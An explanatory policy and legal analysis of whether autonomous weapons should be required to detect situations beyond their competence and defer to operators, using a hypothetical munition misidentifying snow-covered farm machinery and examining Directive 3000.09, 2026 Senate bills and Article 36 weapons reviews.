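# Recognizing the Limits of Competence as an Approval Requirement for Autonomous Weapons

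## What it means for a weapon to know its limits

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some recent designs find their targets with machine learning. Developers give a program many labeled images, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Such programs do well on scenes that resemble their training images, but they can go wrong on other scenes with no outward sign. Unplanned situations arise often in war, so weapons policy and the law of war must address whether a weapon has to be able to detect such a situation and hand the decision to an operator before a military may field it. "Knowing its limits" here means having this ability. The weapon takes a measurement during use and changes its behavior based on the result, which doesn't require awareness.

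A hypothetical munition circles over an area, searches the ground with a camera and dives on armored vehicles. Its developers trained the recognition software on tens of thousands of pictures of open country in summer. Some showed tanks and armored carriers on grass and dirt tracks, and others showed trucks and empty fields for contrast. In January, a brigade launches the munition against an armored column that scouts have reported near a town. Snow covers everything, and the yards are full of tractors, loaders and combine harvesters. These machines are big and flat-sided, some run on tracks, and a harvester's long unloading pipe looks much like a gun barrel. The munition is where its operator wanted it, at the right time, and no part of it has broken. The scenario is plausible, since GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the auditor of the US Congress, lists automatic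 target recognition among the Pentagon's uses of AI.

### Three limits

The operator sets the operational limit by drawing a box on a map and fixing a time window. The munition needs only satellite navigation and a clock to check both. This limit is the easy one to measure, unless an enemy jams or fakes the navigation signal.

The data limit lies where the training examples end. Engineers call an input beyond it out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the training data in a way that may make the model's output unreliable. Nobody can specify this limit exactly. The developers know that they collected no pictures of snow, because someone recorded the season of each picture, but they may not know that nearly all the pictures came from one camera or from the hours around noon.

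The competence boundary is the line beyond which the system's error rate on its task exceeds what its users accept. Setting it requires both measuring the error rate and deciding how much error is tolerable, and it applies to kinds of situation rather than to single pictures. It also depends on the type of error, since a commander will not weigh attacking a harvester and letting a tank escape equally. The main American rule on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, allows for this judgment. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and it expressly rejects the reading that the safest weapon is one that never fires.

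Over the snowy town, the munition is inside its operational limit, outside its data limit and very probably outside its competence boundary. Over snow-covered open steppe it is also outside its data limit, but dark hulls stand out well against white ground, so it might do as well as it did in July. In summer, with tanks under netting along a treeline, it can be well within its data limit and still fail, if the training set held many such pictures and the software kept getting them wrong. A munition that drifts a kilometer past its box on a clear July day may recognize every tank below, but it should not attack any of them, because no commander has considered what else is there.

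The gap between the data limit and the competence boundary causes the most trouble in drafting a rule. Valentin (2022) illustrates the problem with combinations of features in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis from ETH Zürich. Suppose the developers add snowy fields and summer towns to the training set. It now includes snow and towns, but no snowy towns. Should a snowy town count as out-of-distribution even if the model handles it well? Under a rule about novelty it should, and the operator will get many needless queries. A rule about errors would not count it, but then somebody has to measure the model's errors in snowy towns, and a developer with enough pictures to do that could have trained on some of them.

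Militaries try to cover all three limits in an operating envelope, a written list of the conditions (place, time, weather, targets, enemy measures) in which they have approved a system to work. Carmakers use a near equivalent, the "operational design domain". Valentin reports that in 2019 eleven automotive companies made specifying and verifying this domain one of their principles for automated driving, and that they also listed handovers that the vehicle initiates.

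A careful envelope might restrict the munition to attacking armored vehicles between April and October, with no snow cover, at least two kilometers from any built-up area. That would have kept it away from the town. But a machine would have to check these limits in different ways. It could look up the date and the distance to a mapped town, but to check for snow it would need a weather report or have to interpret the camera image. A limit such as "no farm machinery in view" is close to useless, because the munition could check it only with the same software that confuses harvesters with tanks.

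### Why the confidence figure stays high

A recognition program normally reports a confidence figure with each label. Having the munition hold off when that figure is low is not enough, because of how the program produces the figure.

The camera frame enters the program as a grid of numbers. The program multiplies and adds them through many layers, using weights set during training, to produce one score for each label on a fixed list. If the labels are armored vehicle, truck and empty ground, a summer picture of a tank might yield scores of 5, 2 and 0. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives roughly 148, 7.4 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. Armored vehicle gets 148 out of 157, or 95 percent, and the program outputs that label with that share as its confidence.

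Now suppose the system sees a harvester under snow. The list has no entry for a harvester or for "none of these", and the shares must still add up to one. The scores are 3, 0 and −2, each two points lower than before, because the picture matches every label less well. The confidence is still exactly the same, about 95 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and these haven't changed. Unfamiliar input can even raise the confidence. If glare off the snow sharpens an outline enough to double the original scores to 10, 4 and 0, confidence rises to 99.7 percent.

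Training does not prevent this. It pushes the share of the correct label toward 100 percent on the training pictures but does not constrain the scores for anything else. Those scores depend on whichever features happened to separate tanks from trucks on grass. These are perhaps a low boxy outline, tracks and a projecting tube, and the harvester has enough of them.

Developers check whether confidence figures are reliable by gathering all the test pictures that scored around 95 percent and counting how many labels were right. If about 95 in 100 were, the program is well calibrated. But this is an average over the test pictures, and Valentin gives an example of a prediction that is perfectly calibrated overall and badly off for particular inputs. Suppose a munition's test set has nine summer pictures for every snowy one. Labels that are right 99 percent of the time in summer and 59 percent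 of the time in snow average out to exactly 95, so the program passes. If the test set has no snowy pictures, the check doesn't measure accuracy in snow at all.

The confidence figure still has some use. Among familiar kinds of images, a low figure often indicates a difficult one. The figure may also drop on unfamiliar images, but not reliably, so engineers have developed separate methods for detecting unfamiliar input.

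### What a requirement would have to cover

A rule that a weapon must recognize its limits involves several tasks, and failure at any one undoes the others. Somebody first has to define the envelope so that it covers snow and built-up areas. The munition then has to detect in flight that it has left the envelope or reached the edge of its competence. Self-assessment is the system's own estimate, during use, of whether it is inside its competence boundary. Next it has to do something safe, which is not easy for an object that carries explosives, burns fuel and may be unable to land. It also has to alert the operator, in a form that a busy person can act on and over a radio link that may be down. Holding or ending the attack and passing the decision to a person in this way is called deferral. Before the weapon is used, testers have to show that all of this works, including in conditions that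 neither they nor the developers thought to list.

Official terms tend to describe qualities related to a weapon's ability to recognize its limits, rather than that ability itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability there means performing as required "under given conditions", that is, within the system's intended operating range. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. A munition could score well on all of these and still be unable to detect that it is in an unfamiliar town. Robustness is in one way the opposite of self-assessment, since a robust munition carries on where a self-assessing one might stop. A good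 weapon would have both qualities, but testing for one does not measure the other.

Directive 3000.09 comes closer, requiring a weapon that cannot keep within set constraints to end the engagement or get operator input. In June 2026, the same memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

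### How autonomous the weapon is

Whether the munition counts as autonomous depends on how people use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that there is no agreed international definition, and that the American definitions are based on the operator's role rather than technical sophistication.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as a missile that guides itself to the tank its crew chose. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without operator supervision. People often describe the three as having a human in, on or out of the loop. The directive treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones because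 they too can attack without further input.

Whether the munition counts as autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. The munition is therefore autonomous if the operator instructs it to attack any armored vehicles in a given area. But the same munition, running the same software, is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out one column and times the launch so that only that column is very likely to be in view when the camera switches on.

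Real weapons show the same dependence on use. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, though the company's operating procedures leave the final decision to a person. By contrast, Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and strike targets with no operator involved. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s.

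A weapon can also shift from one category toward another in mid-flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and the human choice behind the attack arguably no longer applies. Much the same problem arises for the munition over the town if the column has driven on. In such cases, a weapon that knows its limits would also have to detect that the target its operator selected is no longer there, which no measure of image novelty would pick up.

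A person watching the camera feed would spot the harvester, so supervision can make self-assessment unnecessary, but only while the feed is working. According to the Congressional Research Service, autonomous weapons are attractive because they could operate where communications are poor or absent. In those conditions, the munition's own estimate is all that is left.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If such software placed the box over the town, the first error happened before launch, and no self-assessment aboard the munition could have caught it.

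### Certification without a certificate

"Certification" here means a set of separate approvals, since militaries issue no single certificate for a weapon of this kind. In the United States, these begin with safety certification, which deals with hazards such as accidental detonation or tampering. Test and evaluation uses trials, in development and under realistic conditions, to show how the system performs before and after fielding. A weapons review is the legal check that the new weapon can be used in accordance with international law. Certain autonomous weapons also need a senior review, an extra approval by top Pentagon officials. The munition would not need one if it were used only as a semi-autonomous weapon, but it would if its instruction were "armored vehicles in this box", because the exemptions for autonomous weapons mainly cover supervised defensive systems and non-lethal ones.

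None of these approvals is devoted to whether a weapon recognizes its limits, so the question can go unexamined. The Department of Defense requires tests showing that a weapon's AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the munition's requirements don't cover unfamiliar scenes, it can meet them all without ever being flown over snow. Other parts of the directive could also expose the problem, since it requires trials in realistic environments against an adapting enemy and lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure that designers must minimize.

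Conventional software can be certified with stronger methods than trials. Valentin describes certifiers tracing the possible paths through a program, examining a large but finite set of inputs and events, and often adding mathematical proofs of correctness. Most of these methods do not work for learned models. A neural network may contain millions of intermediate values, too many to enumerate, and none of them corresponds to a concept like "track" or "turret" that an inspector could check. Training is also partly random, so proofs that it reaches the best solution generally do not apply. In 2022 Valentin found almost no established process for certifying such models in any safety-critical field, including civil aviation, although the European regulator had already published a roadmap to fully autonomous airliners by 2035. The evidence for the munition therefore has to come mostly from trials,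 all of them held in conditions that someone selected.

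## The duty to stop or ask the operator in United States rules

The stop-or-ask clause of Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to end an engagement or get operator input when it cannot keep within set constraints. The clause's scope depends on what counts as a constraint, which is much less clear for a snowy town than for a boundary drawn on a map.

The directive is an internal Department of Defense order. The deputy secretary approved the current version in January 2023, and a successor could replace it without a vote in Congress. Its design duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that need no senior review. They therefore cover the munition over the snowy town whether the operator sends it to attack any armored vehicle in a set area or one particular column. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or unarmed drones.

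### Judgment in advance

The Department of Defense first imposes a broader duty to design weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The phrase does not require judgment at the moment of attack. When senior officials review a planned weapon, they check that its design allows for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", wording the department added in 2023. A brigade commander who reads the scouts' report, draws the box and chooses the munition has therefore exercised judgment. But she was judging an attack on tanks and did not know about the harvesters. One could argue that she loses the chance to judge again if the weapon cannot report such a surprise.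 The department could reply that planning is the appropriate level for this weapon, and the wording offers little basis for disputing that, so a duty to notice surprises has to come from something more specific.

### The wording of the clause

The directive requires tests, training and doctrine that together give "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. Under the stop-or-ask clause, one item on its list of required behaviors, the weapon completes its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it terminates the engagement or obtains "additional operator input" before continuing.

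Engineers can build in the duty to stop or ask the operator without much trouble when the limits are a geographic box and a time window. Suppose the munition has four minutes left and spots a tank that it would need five minutes to reach. It can abandon the target, or it can ask the operator for more time and hold off until the operator answers. Jamming makes this harder, because a munition without satellite navigation may not be able to locate the edge of the box. It then can't reliably stay inside the box, so it again has to stop or ask.

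The clause lets designers choose between ending the engagement and asking the operator, even for a weapon whose radio link will probably be down. It also leaves them to decide what counts as an "engagement", because the directive doesn't define the term. If an engagement begins only when the weapon selects a target, a munition that drifts out of its assigned area while still searching has no engagement to terminate. People can do part of what the first sentence requires, for instance by forbidding launches in snow, but they can't do the same for the second sentence, which places the duty on "the systems". A launch rule doesn't help if snow begins to fall when the munition is already in the air.

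For weapons that need senior review, officials confirm before formal development that the design includes the fallback. Their checklist for fielding does not repeat this item. The general policy still requires the department to build confidence in the fallback through testing, but no item on the fielding checklist specifically requires officials to check whether the department has done so.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

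The first version of the directive, issued by the Department of Defense in November 2012, had a narrower clause. It required weapons to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else terminate them or "seek additional human operator input". The clause did not mention area or environment, so a munition that struck a kilometer outside its assigned area but within its time window would have complied with it, even if it broke other rules. A 2017 revision changed only office titles and references, so the wording stood for just over ten years.

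The 2023 version also replaced "seek" with "obtain", so the weapon now needs an answer from the operator. Under the 2012 wording, a munition could radio a question, get no reply within ten seconds and attack, and its makers could argue that it had sought input. The 2023 version loosened the standard for tests and training, which previously had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to provide sufficient confidence that they will. This is more realistic, since no finite number of trials can guarantee how a learned model will behave, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

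Under the 2012 text, if the communications link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform degraded or failed, the weapon could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. The 2023 text contains no equivalent rule and mentions degraded communications only as one possible cause of failure.

Dropping the 2012 rule on lost links changed less than it seems to have. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to pick its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, so it needs senior review. The 2012 rule may not have been an outright ban either, because it was one of the conditions for skipping senior review, and senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside those conditions. It also never covered fully autonomous weapons, which could select targets with or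 without a link. Still, the broader 2023 wording lacks a practical advantage of the 2012 rule, whose trigger was easy to measure because a radio can detect that it has stopped receiving.

### Inside the box and wrong about the target

Written constraints cause little difficulty. If the approved envelope rules out snow, that is an environmental constraint, and a munition over snow has to stop or ask the operator, provided it can detect the snow. Conditions that nobody listed are harder to handle. Suppose the envelope limits the munition to April through October without mentioning snow, and an early storm reaches the town in the last week of October. The munition is within its approved area and time limits when it labels a harvester an armored vehicle with 95 percent confidence.

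A lawyer who thinks the clause applies here would argue that the engagement has to be consistent with what the commander and operator intend, which is to destroy tanks. A munition that cannot tell a tank from a snow-covered harvester cannot carry out that engagement. The directive's stated purpose supports this argument, since its guidelines are meant to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", a term the glossary applies when a weapon uses force on people or things that its commander or operator never meant to target. The clause's history also supports it, because the department extended a rule about time alone to any relevant environmental constraint, and snow that makes the recognition software fail is certainly relevant.

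The case against begins with the word "constraint", which ordinarily means a limit that somebody sets. Nobody sets a scene that the software has never encountered as a limit. Lawyers also often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. Here those items are a time window and an area on a map, which an operator fixes before launch and an instrument can check. An unfamiliar scene is not a limit of that kind. The matching item on the reviewers' checklist uses the word "parameters", which is consistent with this narrower reading.

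The argument from intentions also has a weakness, because the phrase about intentions most naturally describes the limits on an engagement, not the choice of target. In 2012 the phrase plainly described the timeframe, and the 2023 drafters kept it and added area and constraints alongside the timeframe. The checklist covers the choice of target in a separate item, which requires the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" and its planned use to account for risks to non-targets but includes no duty to stop or ask.

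The narrow reading fits the wording better, and the way a fallback works also supports it. A weapon can respond to being "unable" only if something on board detects that it is unable. The drafters could leave this unmentioned for time and position, because a clock and a navigation receiver do the detecting. For recognition, detecting the failure is the hardest part of the problem, and without a way to do it, everything the munition measures is consistent with a successful attack. Drafters who wanted the weapon to detect such failures would probably have written that down.

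If Pentagon lawyers adopted the wide reading, designers would have to supply some measure of whether the software can cope with the scene, because a munition without one could not comply. The measure would not have to be perfect, since the standard is sufficient confidence.

A program office can also add an operational constraint that limits its weapon to familiar scenes. It might specify that the munition engages only while an onboard detector rates the scene as similar enough to the training pictures. A scene that failed this test would then breach an operational constraint on either reading, and the munition would have to stop or ask the operator. The directive allows such a specification but doesn't clearly require it. On the narrow reading, then, a weapon has to react to unfamiliar scenes only if its program office chose to include such a constraint.

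### Failure, and how much caution it calls for

The definition of failure is wider than the clause. It covers any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", and the listed causes include software errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Because of the "or", a system can fail by not performing as intended even when it performs as designed. The munition's strike on the harvesters is therefore a failure, since nobody intended it, even though no part broke and the makers designed the munition to attack anything that scored as an armored vehicle. The department must work to make such strikes rarer and less harmful, whether or not the munition has a duty to stop.

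The goal in the United States rules is to keep unintended engagements at acceptable levels while meeting the mission, rather than to never fire. The sentence that sets this goal dates only from 2023.

The addition affects how sensitive a weapon's self-assessment should be. Suppose the munition has a novelty detector with an adjustable threshold. At a cautious setting, it holds off in 40 of 100 encounters with real tanks and strikes one harvester. At a looser setting, it holds off in only five and strikes four harvesters. Many of the 40 are false deferrals, in which the munition would have acted correctly. Someone who wanted only to avoid wrong strikes would choose the cautious setting or an even stricter one. Under the definition, an official may choose the looser setting if four wrong strikes are acceptable and the mission requires destroying the tanks. The directive doesn't specify how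 many wrong strikes are acceptable, so the official may also decide that four are too many.

The allowance for the mission is part of the definition of minimizing failure and does not apply after detection. The second sentence of the stop-or-ask clause makes no exception for important targets, so a munition that detects that it cannot keep within a constraint must stop or ask, even with a tank in front of it. Designers can balance caution against mission success when they set the detector, but they may not program the munition to ignore a breach it has detected.

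### Status reports and the AI principles

The problems a supervising operator can catch depend partly on what the weapon reports. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and that provides "transparent feedback on system status". The glossary doesn't define status, but it defines an "operating state" as one or more variables reflecting the status of the system, which suggests things like the current mode, remaining fuel and the condition of the link. Over the October snow, the munition could truthfully report that it was working properly and searching, and that it had found an armored vehicle. A designer could add a reading for how familiar the scene is, but a display without one would still show the system's status.

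A neighboring provision, added in 2023, may help more before launch than during flight. It requires the design to include technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain. An auditor could discover, for example, that none of the training images shows snow. The program office could then add snow to the envelope's listed constraints, and the stop-or-ask clause would apply to the previously unlisted October storm.

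The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020: Responsible, Equitable, Traceable, Reliable and Governable. Under the Governable principle, the department will engineer AI to fulfill its intended functions "while possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and will provide the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. This principle contains the directive's only mention of detection as an ability that AI should have.

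Read literally, the Governable principle requires the AI capability itself to detect and avoid unintended consequences. A munition that destroys itself on impact can avoid such a consequence only by detecting it beforehand, so it would have to assess itself, estimating whether the strike in progress is a mistake. But the principle does not mention unfamiliar situations, and its second half, about disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, sounds more like something a person does. A program manager could plausibly argue that an operator with a video feed and an abort button satisfies the principle.

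The Reliable principle doesn't fill the gap, because it calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses, not outside them. The directive also requires Pentagon research and AI officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. Since the Governable principle sets no figure itself, a munition would need a requirement of that kind, such as a minimum share of mistaken strikes that it must catch in trials.

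### Three bills and a committee draft

In 2026 several U.S. senators proposed putting duties like these into law, where the Pentagon could not rewrite them on its own. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO). Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defense spending and the armed services, followed on June 8 with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (RAIDA).

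HALO comes closest to answering the question about the harvester. It adds "a designated set of potential targets" to the limits on time and area, so a munition that attacks farm machinery has breached a stated limit even if nobody thought to exclude snow. The bill would also limit a weapon's "contextual scope", which could include the kind of place where it operates. A commander would have to review any action "likely to result in unintended engagement" before the weapon took it, so the weapon, or someone watching it, would have to estimate how likely a mistake is. This is closer to requiring self-assessment than anything in the other texts.

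The fallback in Schiff's bill is also stricter. The directive lets a weapon either stop or ask, but under HALO it would have to stop and wait until both the operator and the commander have completed an evaluation, including an assessment of deficiencies and recommendations for changes. The commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who for a brigade's munition might be a general far from the front. A loitering munition with twenty minutes of fuel would rarely be able to wait that long. In practice it would often have to abort, which is safer for the town but gives up many attacks that a quick answer could have saved.

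RAIDA, the Coons–Reed bill, appears to weaken the duty to stop or ask the operator. The directive requires a design that keeps the weapon within its limits and makes it stop or ask when it can't stay within them. The bill joins these two requirements with "or", and the second applies "if not designed as described" in the first. Read literally, the provision requires no fallback for a munition designed to stay within limits on time and area, even if jamming carries it outside that area. A weapon designed without such limits would have to stop or ask, but nothing would indicate when. This makes so little sense that the "or" may be a drafting accident, perhaps from turning the directive's "If unable to do so" into a formal list. Officials would still have to apply the words as enacted, although the Pentagon could keep the fuller duty in its own directive.

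RAIDA also shifts detection to people. Its counterpart to the Governable principle calls for human operators to "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors", which removes the ambiguity about whether the machine should do it. The bill would have personnel "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons. This makes sense for a munition with a live video feed, but it does little for one that has lost its link. The bill's list of interface duties omits feedback on system status, which the directive includes and a monitoring operator would need.

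The same bill partly defines "appropriate levels of human judgment." Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 is for those that pose moderate to high risk. These levels rank weapons by danger but don't specify what a person must be able to decide, or when.

Schiff's bill would instead require reports to the operator on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon", in real time or nearly so. A report on quality alone would warn the operator about a fogged lens but not about the problem in October, when the software has a sharp, well-lit picture of an unfamiliar harvester. "Sufficiency" could be read more broadly, so that even a clear picture is insufficient for deciding whether to attack if the software can't use it to tell a harvester from a tank. The operator would then receive a running estimate of whether the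 weapon is operating beyond its competence. The bill doesn't define either word, so a developer could offer an image-sharpness score and claim to have complied.

HALO would also revive the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If the link were degraded or lost, a weapon could not engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. But the bill lets operators select "general classes or specific types of targets" in advance. An operator who enters "armored vehicles in this box" has selected a general class, so the munition could keep searching for targets after the link failed. The rule would stop the munition from switching to new kinds of target, but not from misidentifying a harvester as an armored vehicle.

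Kelly's bill has no clause requiring a weapon to stop or ask its operator. It relies on operators who can supervise the weapon, intervene, and receive enough information about its status and decision logic to understand it. It also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". An early snowfall probably falls outside this list, unless "degraded" includes software that works normally but cannot interpret the scene. Manual control of a flying munition also needs a communications link, which jamming may have cut. All these duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only when appropriate given the system's design. A developer could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a munition designed to fly where no signal reaches.

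On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets military policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safes for manual control, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. These requirements help a person step in, but they don't require a weapon to detect a problem and stop on its own. The draft would also write the directive's existing review process into law, and would keep the "or" if it copies the Coons–Reed wording.

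### The position in December 2026

The White House memorandum signed on June 5 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. CSIS reports that the memorandum also ordered a review every year after that, to keep pace with what AI can do. In early December there was still no public sign of a new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes plans for a single headquarters for the military's drone efforts, due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, but does not mention a reissued directive. This is only weak evidence that the update is unfinished, since an article about organizational deadlines could easily leave it out, and the Pentagon might have finished a text without releasing it.

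Nobody outside the department can therefore tell whether the rewrite will keep the stop-or-ask clause. Keeping pace with new capabilities could mean adding a clearer duty to detect unfamiliar situations, or removing duties that slow a weapon down. The Pentagon's earlier policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models suggests the second, and the Arms Control Association reports that the order implied reconsidering the department's previous restraints. But that policy concerned contract terms, and a department that wants fewer limits from its vendors could still want its munitions to stay within set operating limits.

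Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the three bills or the committee's draft. On July 14 the Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed to move toward debate on the authorization act, voting 50 to 46 in favor, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the military spending bill, still cited the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests it had not yet become law. The House has its own version, and the two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it.

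If the authorization act passes with the Coons–Reed "or", it would not require a weapon designed to stay within its limits to stop or ask the operator when it exceeds them. Only the directive would require that, and the Pentagon is under orders to reconsider the directive every year.

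## Weapons reviews and the law of war

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own authority, but not the law of war, the treaties and customs that limit how any military may fight. That law has rules on doubt about a target and on canceling an attack that turns out to be wrong, and most states must check every new weapon against the law before using it. Although the law has no clause on unfamiliar situations, these rules support an argument that it already requires a weapon to be able to recognize doubt. The argument is harder to make when nobody is watching the weapon.

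### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, China and Russia, but the United States, Israel and India have not. Buying counts as acquiring, so a party must also review weapons it orders from a foreign maker, such as the munition over the snowy town. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty creates no inspectorate. It doesn't require states to publish their findings, and they rarely do.

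A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the type of weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. The reviewer then applies the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are indiscriminate. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The munition carries an ordinary warhead, so its review depends mostly on the rule about indiscriminate weapons. The crew aims an artillery shell, so the shell's reviewer mainly needs to know how close it lands to the aim point. The munition does part of the aiming itself, so its reviewer has to consider how well the software distinguishes tanks from everything else, which varies with the scene.

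The protocol's negotiators did not want reviewers to consider every possible abuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, therefore interprets Article 36 as concerning a weapon's normal or expected use. This works well for a rifle, but for learned recognition software it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the description of use. If the army describes summer attacks in open country, good test results from July support approval, and the reviewer has no obvious reason to ask about snow. The same results would leave out much of the year if the army described year-round use in northern Europe.

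If an army plans to fight in January, using the munition in January is part of its expected use. The early storm in October is a closer case because nobody planned for it, but anyone who knows the local climate would expect one in some years, and a reviewer could reasonably count foreseeable weather as part of expected use. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" also lets the reviewer approve the munition for open country and rule it out over snow or near towns. In the United States, such a condition could become one of the constraints that trigger the stop-or-ask clause. But reviewers will only write the condition about snow if someone tells them that the training pictures contain no snow.

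The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, because it signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon has required reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and its current orders, including Directive 3000.09, repeat the requirement. Its lawyers apply the treaties the country has joined and customary law, which binds states through their general practice and bans indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC has argued that every state must review its weapons, since a state can't reliably avoid using illegal ones without checking, but it is unsettled whether customary law requires reviews. The Pentagon could therefore probably loosen its review procedure without breaking international law, but it could not lawfully use an indiscriminate weapon that a looser procedure let through.

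### The argument from doubt

Under Article 50 of the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and the attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not.

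A human gunner who sees a harvester in the snow may hesitate because its long pipe sits at an odd angle for a gun, or because tanks rarely park in a row beside a barn. Once she hesitates, these rules require her to look again or hold her fire. Suppose her army replaces her with the munition, whose software assigns 95 percent to anything with tracks and a low outline. The doubt that would have triggered the presumption never arises, and no one makes the discovery that would have ended the attack. Because states have to carry out their treaties in good faith, the argument goes, a state may not escape the rules by removing the only step at which doubt could arise. A state that hands recognition to a machine would then have to give the machine some way to register doubt, or keep a person involved who can doubt what it recognizes.

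The treaty's wording gives this only limited support. The presumption in Article 52 covers doubt about how people are using a civilian object, for example whether soldiers have set up a command post in a school. Over the town, the problem is identifying the object. Neither someone who recognizes the harvester nor someone who mistakes it for a tank has any doubt about whether it is civilian. Article 50 might apply to a farmer in the cab, but the munition doesn't search for people. The duty to verify does cover mistaken identity, but it requires only what is feasible.

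States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available indicates a military target.

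None of these texts gives a number that an engineer could program. Treating the munition's 95 percent confidence as 5 percent doubt would not work, because the munition reports the same figure for a harvester. A measure of how unfamiliar the scene is would be more useful, but unfamiliarity isn't doubt in the legal sense. Snow-covered steppe is new to the software, but the dark hulls on it may still plainly be tanks.

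### When nobody is watching

These duties, including the duty to cancel an attack, bind people and the states they serve, not the munition. A UN group of governmental experts has worked for years on possible rules for autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

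Article 57 doesn't specify to whom an error must become apparent. Britain declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. An operator with live video and an abort button meets that test, but if jamming cuts the link a minute after launch, nobody does. Even if the harvester then fills the munition's camera frame, no human learns of it. On a literal reading, the error hasn't become apparent, so nobody breaks the rule when the munition dives.

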